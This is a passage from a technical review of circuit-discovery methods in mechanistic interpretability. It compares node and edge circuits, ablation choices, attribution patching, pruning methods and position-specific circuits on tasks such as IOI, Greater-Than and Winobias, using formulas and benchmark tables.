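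The third circuit comes from a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of how Pythia-2.8B recalls facts about athletes. Each prompt gives one example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then names a player such as Phil Simms, whose sport the model has to choose from football, basketball and baseball. The corrupted prompt names a player of a different sport, such as Babe Ruth.

Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate the part of the model that looks up the sport, not every component needed to produce the answer. In their account, the first two layers combine the parts of the name, MLP blocks at the last token of the name look up the sport, and later attention heads move that information to the end of the prompt.

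Miller and colleagues had to fill in details to turn this into a set of edges. The exact set is "somewhat ambiguous", according to the documentation for auto-circuit's *Sports players official*. Nanda and colleagues had worked out in more detail how the model combines two-token names, but the re-test used three-token names, which provided more examples. The code therefore includes every connection among most of the components in the first two layers. At the last token of the name, a comment in the code describes MLP blocks up to layer 8, but the code itself includes them up to layer 15.

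Miller and colleagues report only tests of this circuit's edges at specific token positions, so their results don't show what happens when nodes replace edges or when the test covers all positions. They varied the replacement value and the metric. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct sport has the highest logit of the three sports, so random guessing would score 33%.

Under mean ablation, the fully ablated model scored about 33%, as expected from a model with no information about the player. Under resample ablation, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the resampled activations contain a different player's sport and push the model towards it. The circuit may therefore carry information about the correct sport and still score 0%, since it could raise that sport's logit on every prompt without raising it above the wrong sport's. The probability of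 the correct sport, which can reflect such partial changes, was also lower under resampling than under mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues accept that this result doesn't contradict the original, narrower claim. They also found that ablating only the circuit destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement. This supports the idea that Nanda and colleagues had found a place where the model recalls the fact, even if the circuit can't produce the answer when the rest of the model is supplying a different one.

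### Other tests of the IOI and docstring circuits

Two other studies from 2024 also found that published circuits fall short of the full model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. They used resample ablation and measured the difference between the two output distributions with KL divergence. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. This fits the large differences between prompts that Miller and colleagues found, but the search picked out the worst cases, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

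*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) requires an ideal circuit to perform as well as the full model, to contain no redundant edges, and to be necessary, so that the model loses the ability when the circuit is removed. The study tested these requirements statistically on two synthetic circuits and four from trained transformers, all previously published. The latter four didn't strictly meet the ideal, although the docstring circuit passed the test for redundant edges. Neither study repeats Miller and colleagues' comparison of units, so the two studies support the general doubt about these circuits more than the particular differences between node-level and edge-level scores.

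### Should the test match the claim?

Miller and colleagues propose that a test should use the same units as the claim, a rule that is sound, within limits. By that standard, the 87% score is weak evidence for the connections in Wang and colleagues' diagram, because it was measured on a larger circuit than the one the diagram shows.

The rule is harder to apply to circuits described in words and diagrams. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues wrote down the exact edges after the original study, and the programmer of auto-circuit added the positions based on his own reading of the paper. The docstring and sports circuits also had to be interpreted. A bad score on a matched test may mean that the original claim is wrong or that someone translated it into code incorrectly. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by publishing the exact edges and positions with the circuit.

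The rule also doesn't determine what should replace an ablated activation. Miller and colleagues say that there often isn't a clearly correct choice. A reader disagreed, arguing that a sufficiently clear question always has a correct ablation, such as zero ablation for asking how a model produces a behaviour from scratch. One of the researchers replied that they had been trying to make the same point.

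The same discussion produced a useful way to compare mean and resample ablation. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the restricted model's output when the circuit receives the clean input *x* and the complement has the corrupted activations *y*. The quantity of interest could be the average output over many corrupted prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}[f(x,y)]$$

Mean ablation averages the activations first and computes *f*(*x*, 𝔼[*y*]), while resample ablation computes *f*(*x*, *y*) for a single corrupted prompt. Both use little compute to approximate the average output over corrupted prompts, and they can disagree because the model isn't linear. Averaging the outputs from many corrupted prompts for each clean one would give a closer approximation but take more compute.

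The reader also suggested treating token positions as part of the choice of reference prompts. The researcher rejected this because the positions specify where the circuit's edges exist. That seems right. Edges and positions are part of the claim about the model, so the claim can determine how to test them. The replacement value depends instead on what the experimenter wants to count as part of the task.

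Even a good score on a matched test doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that would pass. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues that several circuits can preserve the same behaviour, so the result depends on which one the researcher reports. It recommends that researchers state the exact subgraph, the pruning threshold, and the level at which they compare the circuit with others.

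## Comparing node circuits and edge circuits of the same size

Miller and colleagues re-tested existing circuits. A researcher who has not yet found a circuit can first choose whether to search for a set of nodes or a set of edges. Comparing these options means finding a circuit of each kind and testing which reproduces the model better, rather than scoring one circuit with both a node-level and an edge-level test. The comparison is fair only if the two circuits are the same size, which requires a common measure of size.

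### The weighted edge count

Mueller and colleagues convert everything to edges. In their benchmark, including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only some of the neurons in a node's output, each outgoing edge counts as that fraction of an edge:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

A neuron here is a single dimension of a node's output vector. *N*ᵤ is the set of neurons in node *u*, and *N*_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size as a proportion.

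Suppose that in Pythia-160m some information runs from the embedding to a first-layer head *A*, from *A* to a seventh-layer head *B*, and from *B* to the output. As an edge circuit, this route has three edges, or 0.03% of the model's 11,467. As a node circuit, it consists of the embedding, *A* and *B*, which have 157, 144 and 66 outgoing edges. Counting all of these edges gives the node circuit a size of 367 edges, or 3.2% of the model, which is about 122 times the size of the edge circuit.

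Most of those 367 edges lead to nodes outside the circuit, so they have no effect in a node-level test. Only six can affect the result: three from the embedding (to *A*, *B* and the output), two from *A* (to *B* and the output) and one from *B* to the output. If the rule counted only edges between kept nodes, the node circuit would be twice as large as the edge circuit. The rule therefore heavily penalizes node circuits.

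It also makes small node circuits impossible. The benchmark tests circuits at nine size limits, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. In Pythia-160m, the four smallest limits would allow 11, 22, 57 and 114 edges, so head *A* wouldn't fit within any of them. To avoid empty circuits, Mueller and colleagues ran their node-level methods on single neurons. One of the 768 neurons in *A*'s output counts as only about 0.19 of an edge. This solves the problem, but their "node" circuits are then sets of neurons while their edge circuits connect whole heads and MLP blocks, so the two kinds of circuit differ in granularity as well as in unit.

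### Scores over a range of sizes

A method can look better or worse depending on where the researcher cuts off its list of components. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness *f*, on the scale where a fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1, at every size limit and combine the results. Let *C*ₖ be the circuit that a method finds when it may use a proportion *k* of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

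$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

They approximate both areas by drawing straight lines between the sizes they tested.

CPR measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how closely the method's circuits match the full model, including the parts that hurt performance, and 0 is best. For CPR, the method keeps the components with the highest scores, and for CMD it keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

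If a method's circuits matched the model at every size, its CPR would be 1 and its CMD would be 0. CPR, like logit difference recovered, can exceed the full model's value, so CMD is closer to faithfulness as defined here.

Both scores give most of their weight to large circuits, because half of the range of *k* lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. Differences among the very small circuits that people can read barely affect either score. If every circuit short of the full model fails completely (*f* = 0), CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75, which is roughly what randomly chosen edges score. If circuits with up to 20% of the edges fail completely and those with at least 50% match the full model, CMD is 0.35. If those thresholds are 1% and 2% instead, CMD is 0.015.

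### Attribution patching

Measuring the effect of each edge exactly takes a separate run of the model per edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. With *z*ᵤ and *z̃*ᵤ for the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and *m* for the logit difference, the estimated effect of an edge is

$$\hat s(u,v) = (z_u - \tilde z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\text{input}(v)}$$

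The first factor is how much *u*'s output differs between the prompts. The second is how strongly the logit difference responds to a small change in *v*'s input, measured on the clean prompt. This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP). Node attribution patching (NAP) replaces the second factor with the gradient of the logit difference with respect to *u*'s own output.

The two scores have a simple relationship. Since *u*'s output is a separate term in the input to every later node, the chain rule gives

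$$\hat s(u) = \sum_v \hat s(u,v)$$

A node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. A node with one edge at +3 and another at −3 scores 0, so a node-level search drops both edges. A node with one edge at +3 and a hundred at 0 scores 3, so the search keeps all 101.

A gradient at one point can be misleading because the model isn't linear. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its input may do nothing even though a large change would redirect it. The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over *Z* points between the corrupted and clean values:

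$$\hat s(u) = (z_u - \tilde z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{Z}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_u}\right|_{\tilde z_u + \frac{j}{Z}(z_u-\tilde z_u)}$$

Mueller and colleagues use five interpolation points. They call the method NAP-IG for nodes and EAP-IG for edges. A variant, EAP-IG-inputs, takes less compute because it interpolates only the embeddings and runs the model to get the intermediate activations, rather than repeating the procedure for every layer.

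### Node and edge results on the benchmark

The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Besides IOI, its tasks are addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt (MCQA), and school science questions (ARC), which come in an easy and a challenge set. The table gives the public test results. For edges, the integrated-gradients version shown is EAP-IG-inputs.

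| Task, model | CMD: NAP | CMD: EAP | CMD: NAP-IG | CMD: EAP-IG | CPR: NAP | CPR: EAP | CPR: NAP-IG | CPR: EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 1.85 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.52 | 3.20 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 2.08 |
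| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
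| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

Edge circuits have lower (better) CMD than node circuits in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. Averaged over the 11 rows, NAP scores 0.39 and EAP 0.08, while NAP-IG scores 0.32 and EAP-IG 0.07. A typical NAP score is about what a method would get if its circuits failed at sizes up to 20% of the edges and matched the model at 50%. On ARC with Llama-3.1, the node circuits do little better than random edges, which score 0.74.

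Edge circuits have a less consistent advantage on CPR. NAP-IG beats EAP-IG on MCQA with Llama-3.1 (1.87 against 1.05) and with Gemma-2 (1.71 against 1.64), and they tie on the easy ARC questions with Gemma-2. But a CPR as far above 1 as these MCQA scores isn't evidence of faithfulness. On a second, private test set, NAP-IG again beats EAP-IG on MCQA with both models, and the edge advantage on the ARC challenge set nearly disappears (0.31 for EAP-IG against 0.26 for NAP-IG).

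Mueller and colleagues suggest that node circuits do poorly because each node counts as many edges. If so, part of the gap comes from the counting rule. In another test, which avoids this rule, they trained a small transformer to implement a known IOI circuit and checked how well each method ranked the true edges above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. NAP scored 0.30, NAP-IG 0.62, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71. The edge methods still score higher, but integrated gradients bring the node method much closer. However, this test ranks edges, so it also favours methods that score them.

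*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes newer methods that all work with edges or paths, so it adds no new node methods to the comparison. Some improve slightly on the earlier edge scores. For example, averaging the scores from four edge methods gave a CMD of 0.04 on MCQA with Qwen-2.5, where the best earlier method had 0.05. But using a finer unit doesn't by itself make a circuit more faithful. The path method did as well as any other on IOI in GPT-2 (0.02) but scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02.

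### Why a list of nodes doesn't give the edges

Searching for nodes and then connecting them would be convenient because nodes are few. Conmy and colleagues did this in 2023 when they compared ACDC, which tests edges, with two node-based methods. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask that switches nodes on or off, and Head Importance Scoring estimates each node's effect from gradients. To get edges from the node scores, Conmy and colleagues included every edge between two sufficiently important nodes.

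Miller and colleagues point out that this can make it impossible to rank the edges correctly, because two nodes can each be important while the edge between them is not. For example, in the tiny compiled transformer that computes the proportion of "x" characters, the computation runs from the input to an MLP block, then to an attention head, and then to the output. The input also has a direct edge to the head, which matters under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Any threshold that includes the edges from the input to the MLP block and from the block to the head also includes the input and the head, so it must include the direct edge between them. This rule therefore cannot recover the resample-ablation circuit from any node ranking, however accurate.

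Miller and colleagues rewrote both node-based methods to score edges and tested them, along with ACDC, on this model and another that reverses a list. Both models came from Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. For each method, they varied the threshold and plotted the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included. All three methods recovered the circuits perfectly when the list of true edges contained only those that matter under resample ablation, but none did when the researchers used Conmy and colleagues' original list, which contains the edges that matter under zero ablation.

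So the node-based methods could find the right edges in these models when they scored edges directly. Their weaker results in the original comparison don't necessarily mean that masks or gradients are worse than ACDC's search. But the published curves for these two models cover only the edge versions, so they don't show how much of the original deficit came from the conversion and how much from the mismatched ablation. Tracr models are also far simpler than trained ones.

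### Pruning edges from the start

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn which edges to keep by gradient descent. Each edge from *u* to *v* has a mask μᵤᵥ between 0 and 1, which mixes the current output of *u* with its stored corrupted output:

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_u \big[\mu_{uv} h_u + (1-\mu_{uv})\tilde z_u\big]$$

Training adjusts the masks to keep the output distribution close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible to 0. After training, a threshold determines which edges stay in the circuit. Unlike attribution patching, this method accounts for interactions between edges because it adjusts all the masks at once.

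On an IOI dataset with 30 templates, Edge Pruning's circuit in GPT-2 small kept 1.2% of the edges and was as faithful as ACDC's, which kept 3.2%. When all methods kept about 3.4% of the edges and used 200 examples, the KL divergence from the full model (0 means identical output distributions) was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Edge Pruning also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, but with zero ablation and the zero-ablation list of edges.

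Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty reaching very small circuits with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node. An edge survives only if both its own mask and its source node's mask are on. Switching off one node therefore removes all its outgoing edges at once, which speeds up the search. They didn't compare their edge-first method with pure node pruning because Conmy and colleagues had found such methods much worse than ACDC, but the problem with the conversion weakens that reason.

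### Pruning nodes, then edges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, mask nodes at several levels at once: whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and neurons. Each mask mixes clean and corrupted activations, as in Edge Pruning. Training penalises divergence from the full model's output, too small a gap between the right and wrong answers, and the number of active masks. The second penalty rewards good performance on the task, which isn't always the same as matching the full model.

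They compared the resulting circuits with those found by Edge Pruning in GPT-2 small on IOI, gendered pronouns ("So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he") and Greater-Than. To convert their nodes to edges, they assumed that the remaining nodes were fully connected.

| Task | Method | Edges kept | MLP blocks kept | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Node pruning | 6.27% | 6 of 12 | 0.466 | 0.958 |
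| IOI | Edge Pruning | 5.23% | 12 of 12 | 0.169 | 0.952 |
| Gendered pronouns | Node pruning | 5.31% | 3 of 12 | 0.337 | 0.984 |
| Gendered pronouns | Edge Pruning | 1.12% | 12 of 12 | 0.070 | 0.988 |
| Greater-Than | Node pruning | 0.79% | 6 of 12 | 0.048 | 0.992 |
| Greater-Than | Edge Pruning | 1.25% | 12 of 12 | 0.044 | 0.970 |

On IOI and gendered pronouns, Edge Pruning's circuits have fewer edges than node pruning's and stay closer to the full model's output. On Greater-Than, node pruning keeps fewer edges, with almost the same divergence from the full model's output. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of these differences because it measures only which answer the circuit scores higher. Node pruning's circuits have fewer MLP blocks on all three tasks.

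These edge counts also depend on the conversion rule. Haider and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 34 heads and six MLP blocks. In the GPT-2 graph with 32,491 edges, about 6% of the edges have both ends among these nodes, the embedding and the output, in line with the published figure. Counting all the outgoing edges of the same nodes, as the weighted edge count does for whole components, gives about 28%. The weighted count would be lower if it allowed for the neurons pruned inside those components. The same circuit could look about the same size as an edge circuit in one paper and several times larger in another.

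Haider and colleagues also pruned edges after pruning nodes, starting from circuits slightly different from those in the main comparison. Edge compression is the percentage of the model's edges that the circuit leaves out.

| Task | Stage | Edge compression | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Nodes only | 93.4% | 0.984 | 7.920 | 0.644 |
| IOI | Nodes, then edges | 97.1% | 0.961 | 6.449 | 0.626 |
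| Gendered pronouns | Nodes only | 95.2% | 0.934 | 3.000 | 0.351 |
| Gendered pronouns | Nodes, then edges | 98.8% | 0.976 | 3.159 | 0.371 |

On IOI, the second stage cut the remaining edges from 6.6% to 2.9% of the model. This is a gain of only 3.7 percentage points, but it removed more than half of the edges that were left. On gendered pronouns, the gain of 3.6 points removed three quarters of them. The divergence from the full model barely changed in either case, which is good evidence that most connections between important nodes were unnecessary. The Tracr model shows the same problem on a smaller scale, but this result comes from a trained model.

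Accuracy fell on IOI and rose on gendered pronouns, so removing edges has no consistent effect on performance. Haider and colleagues' figures don't fully support their claim that the final circuits beat the baselines on edge compression. DiscoGP, which also prunes individual weights and uses zero ablation, reached 98.49% on IOI, and Edge Pruning reached 98.88% on gendered pronouns.

### Cost, readability and specificity

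Searching for node circuits takes less memory than searching for edge circuits. In Edge Pruning, each node receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, so the nodes can't all read from one shared residual stream, and the program has to keep a list of every earlier output. Node pruning avoids this because it leaves the residual stream intact. On GPT-2 small, Haider and colleagues report that node pruning used 6.3 GB of memory and took 350 seconds, while Edge Pruning used 33.4 GB and took 2,756 seconds. EAP took only 21 seconds but used 72.8 GB, largely because that implementation loaded the whole dataset as one batch.

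The difference matters more in larger models. Haider and colleagues ran node pruning on Llama-3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU, while Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs to apply Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. Pruning nodes first also reduces the memory needed to prune edges afterward. On IOI, the second stage needed only 1.3 GB of extra memory.

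A node list is also easier to read than an edge list. In Llama-3.2 1B, node pruning left 58 of 512 heads for IOI, few enough for Haider and colleagues to examine what each attended to and how it changed the logits. They found heads resembling the Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads of GPT-2. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning found circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions with 1,041 edges when the prompt gave instructions and 1,464 when it gave examples. Both had less than 0.04% of the model's edges and came within three percentage points of its accuracy. But Bhaskar and colleagues analysed only a small region by hand, and they acknowledge that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret.

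A list of nodes doesn't show how they interact. Haider and colleagues say that their masks don't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information, or in which direction. Even if a node circuit for IOI reproduced the model perfectly, a researcher would still have to test edges to show that the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers.

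## Finding and scoring circuits position by position

A position-specific test needs a circuit that specifies token positions. Most automatic searches don't produce one, because they include or exclude each edge at all positions at once. Researchers who find circuits by hand can specify positions, often by looking at which tokens a head attends to. Haklay and colleagues object that the manual approach doesn't scale, leaves room for human bias, and treats strong attention as a sign of a causal connection, which it may not be. They propose an automatic search that scores each edge separately at each position.

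### What a single decision per edge hides

Attribution patching can score an edge at each token. Researchers usually add these scores to get a single score for the edge. The table shows four invented edges on a four-token prompt. Each number estimates how much ablating the edge at that token alone would reduce the logit difference.

| Edge | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
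| A | 10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Edge A has the largest effects, but they have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so it ranks last. Edge D ranks above C because its four modest effects add up to more than C's one large effect. Haklay and colleagues call the first problem cancellation and the second overestimation.

To a linear approximation, each sum gives the effect of ablating an edge at every token. Ablating A at all four tokens lowers the logit difference by only 1, and ablating D everywhere does more damage than ablating C everywhere. The sums are therefore the right scores for a search that must keep or drop each edge at all tokens. But such a search can't keep C at token 1 and drop it at the other three, where it has no effect, and its output doesn't show that A has opposite effects at different tokens. A's sum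 is also sensitive to estimation error, since a 10% error in the estimate at token 1 is as large as the total.

To see how much this matters in a real model, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts in three ways. Their baseline ranking summed absolute scores over all tokens and prompts. They measured cancellation by comparing the baseline with a ranking that summed signed scores over the tokens of each prompt before taking absolute values, and overestimation by comparing it with a ranking that counted only an edge's largest absolute score on each prompt. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three subsets of the data.

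| Edges compared | Difference from cancellation | Control | Difference from overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

In the GPT-2 graph with 32,491 edges, the top 1% is about 325 edges. Changing the ranking method replaces about 56 of them, while changing the prompts replaces 12 or 13. The lists differ most at the top, where the edges of a small circuit are chosen. Still, more than 80% of the top edges are the same under either method, and the comparison doesn't show which ranking gives the more faithful circuit.

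### Scoring connections between tokens

Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which uses a graph with a separate copy of every head, MLP block, embedding and output at each token position. An edge between two components at the same position gets the usual attribution score, calculated from the activations and gradient at that position.

A circuit with only same-token edges would have no path from "Mary" near the start of an IOI prompt to the last token, where the model has to predict the name. Only attention moves information between tokens, so PEAP adds edges from a head's copy at one token to the same head's copies at later tokens.

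With *q*ₜ for the query at token *t*, and *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ for the key and value at token *i*, a head with attention weights *a*ᵢ has the output

$$z_t = W_O \sum_{i\le t} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and *W*_O converts the result into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. For each token *j* that the head can read, PEAP recomputes the output after each of three replacements:

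- **Value:** The corrupted *v*ⱼ replaces the clean one. The attention weights stay the same, so only the content that the head takes from token *j* changes.
- **Key:** The corrupted *k*ⱼ replaces the clean one. This changes the weight on token *j* and also the weights on all the other tokens, because they must sum to 1.
- **Query:** The corrupted *q*ₜ replaces the clean one, but only in the comparison with *k*ⱼ. The comparisons with other tokens still use the clean query.

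With *z̃*ₜ for the recomputed output and *m* for the logit difference, the score of the connection is

$$\hat s = (z_t - \tilde z_t)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_t}$$

(Haklay and colleagues use the opposite sign, but they select edges by absolute score, so the choice doesn't affect the circuit.)

Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 4 and 0 and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so its output is 3, and each unit of output adds 2 to the logit difference. If the corrupted value at the first token is 0, the output falls to 0 and the value connection scores 6. If the corrupted key makes the weights equal, the output falls to 2 and the key connection scores 2. If the corrupted query lowers the first token's weight to 0.25, the output falls to 1 and the query connection scores 4.

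Recomputing the head's output fully accounts for the softmax, so the linear approximation covers only what happens after the head. This avoids the misleading gradients that arise when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. Same-token edges that feed a head's queries and keys still have this problem, because PEAP scores them with the ordinary gradient.

### Assembling the circuit

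Haklay and colleagues keep the circuit connected by using a slightly modified version of a greedy search by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov. The search starts with the model's output at the last token. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into nodes already in the circuit, along with the node that edge comes from. After a set number of steps, it removes any node that has no path back to an embedding.

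Every remaining edge then lies on a path through the model. But a strong edge in an early layer can't enter the circuit until the search has added the edges connecting it to the output, some of which may be weak.

### Matching up prompts of different lengths

Averaging position-specific scores over many prompts only makes sense if a position has the same role in every prompt. This is true of the Greater-Than prompts, which all come from one template and have the same number of tokens. The IOI templates differ in length and wording, so Wang and colleagues identified five single-token roles that every prompt shares, such as the indirect object and the last token. Some earlier automatic methods could also account for positions, but researchers had mainly tried them on prompts that matched token for token.

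Haklay and colleagues generalise the idea of shared roles with a schema, an ordered list of named spans that together cover the whole prompt. For example, the subject span could be "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the two words "Black Plague" in another prompt. Their handwritten schema for IOI has nine spans, some containing a single name and others a phrase such as "to the store".

Each span acts as one position in a graph that all the prompts share. To score an edge *e* in this graph, the method adds up the scores of the token-level edges it stands for and averages the totals over the prompts:

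$$\hat s(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} \hat s_x(e')$$

*D* is the set of prompts, and *f*ₓ(*e*) is the set of token-level edges that *e* covers in the prompt *x*. To test a finished circuit on a prompt, the experimenter converts each of its edges back into token-level edges and ablates all the others. Each edge is therefore either kept for every token in a span or ablated for all of them.

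This formula adds signed scores, so scores can still cancel within a span or between prompts. Shorter spans reduce cancellation within a prompt but require the prompts to share more structure. Using a schema with a single span for the whole prompt would be almost the same as ignoring positions.

### Getting a language model to write the schema

Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of the task, and applying it to hundreds of prompts is tedious. Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both jobs. They gave it three groups of five prompts, asked for a schema for each group, and had it merge the three schemas into one. Claude applied the merged schema to the 15 prompts, with up to three attempts at each. If it failed on 20% or more of the prompts, the process started again.

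Claude then divided each prompt in the dataset into the schema's spans, and a program checked that the spans were in the right order and that each token belonged to exactly one. Haklay and colleagues accepted a run if at least 90% of the prompts passed. For their main results, they used the best of three runs in each case. In those runs, between 92.4% and 100% of the prompts passed, and a human annotator agreed with between 81.5% and 100% of Claude's spans, depending on the task. In one of the other runs, only 48.1% passed. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet the thresholds. All of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may well be more reliable.

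A schema that makes sense to a reader can still group tokens that the model treats differently. To prevent this, the researchers gave Claude a saliency mask, which marks the tokens with the most influence on the output. The saliency of token *t* combines its embedding *e*ₜ with the gradient of the logit difference:

$$s(t) = \lVert e_t\cdot\nabla_{e_t} m\rVert$$

A softmax converts these scores into shares that add up to 1, and the mask marks each token whose share is above the average for the prompt. The instructions told Claude to give a token its own span if the mask marked that token or its role in many prompts.

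The effect is clear in Greater-Than, where GPT-2 small reads the starting year as two tokens, such as "17" and "41", and only "41" determines which endings are valid. Claude put all four digits in one span without the mask, but separated the two tokens when it had the mask, as the human schema does.

### How faithful the circuits are

Haklay and colleagues searched for circuits on 500 prompts per task and evaluated them on another 500. They excluded prompts from both sets if the division into spans failed the program's check, but kept prompts that passed even if Claude had put some tokens in the wrong span. They report two measures. Soft faithfulness is the restricted model's score on the task metric divided by the full model's, as in logit difference recovered. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the two models have the same most likely next token.

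The hard measure is stricter because the restricted model has to choose the right token from the whole vocabulary, whereas the logit difference compares only two answers. But the hard measure doesn't capture how strongly the model prefers its answer. A circuit that halves the logit difference between two names on every prompt could score 100% on the hard measure and 50% on the soft one.

They tested Greater-Than on GPT-2 small and IOI on both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. The third task, Winobias, tests for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" refers to the doctor, but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer on 64.8% of such prompts. The researchers kept only the prompts that produced this mistake, to find the components responsible for it.

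In all four combinations of task and model, position-specific circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. The schemas compared as follows:

| Task and model | Human schema against generated schemas |
|---|---|
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | No significant difference with the mask; without it, worse for small circuits and better for large ones |
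| IOI, GPT-2 small | Generated schemas closely match the human one |
| IOI, Llama-3-8B | Generated schemas slightly ahead in the main runs, but no significant difference overall |
| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | Comparable with the mask, though the human schema generally does best |

Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human IOI schema may suit Llama less well because it came from research on GPT-2 small. However, the repeated runs showed no significant difference, so there may be no real difference to explain. The results support using generated schemas where a good human one isn't available.

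On Winobias, soft faithfulness fell below zero for small circuits before rising again. The full model gives the wrong answer a higher logit on these prompts, so its logit difference is negative. A small circuit that favors the correct answer has a positive logit difference, and dividing that by the full model's gives a negative score. The small circuits often predicted the correct occupation, and the biased answers returned as the circuits grew. The effect was stronger in the position-specific circuits. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components push towards both answers. A researcher looking for the cause of the bias would count these small circuits as failures, even though they answer the question better than the full model.

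The comparison doesn't show why position-specific circuits do better. They avoid much of the cancellation and overestimation in the ranking, and they can also leave out an edge at tokens where it does nothing or causes harm. Testing an all-position circuit chosen by absolute scores would help separate these explanations. If it closed most of the gap, the improvement would come mainly from better edge ranking.

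### Counting edges with and without positions

The size advantage also depends on how the researcher counts. An edge in an all-position circuit is one connection in the diagram but has a copy at each token. For a prompt with *n* tokens, the position-specific graph of GPT-2 small has about

$$32{,}491\,n + 3\cdot 144\cdot\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

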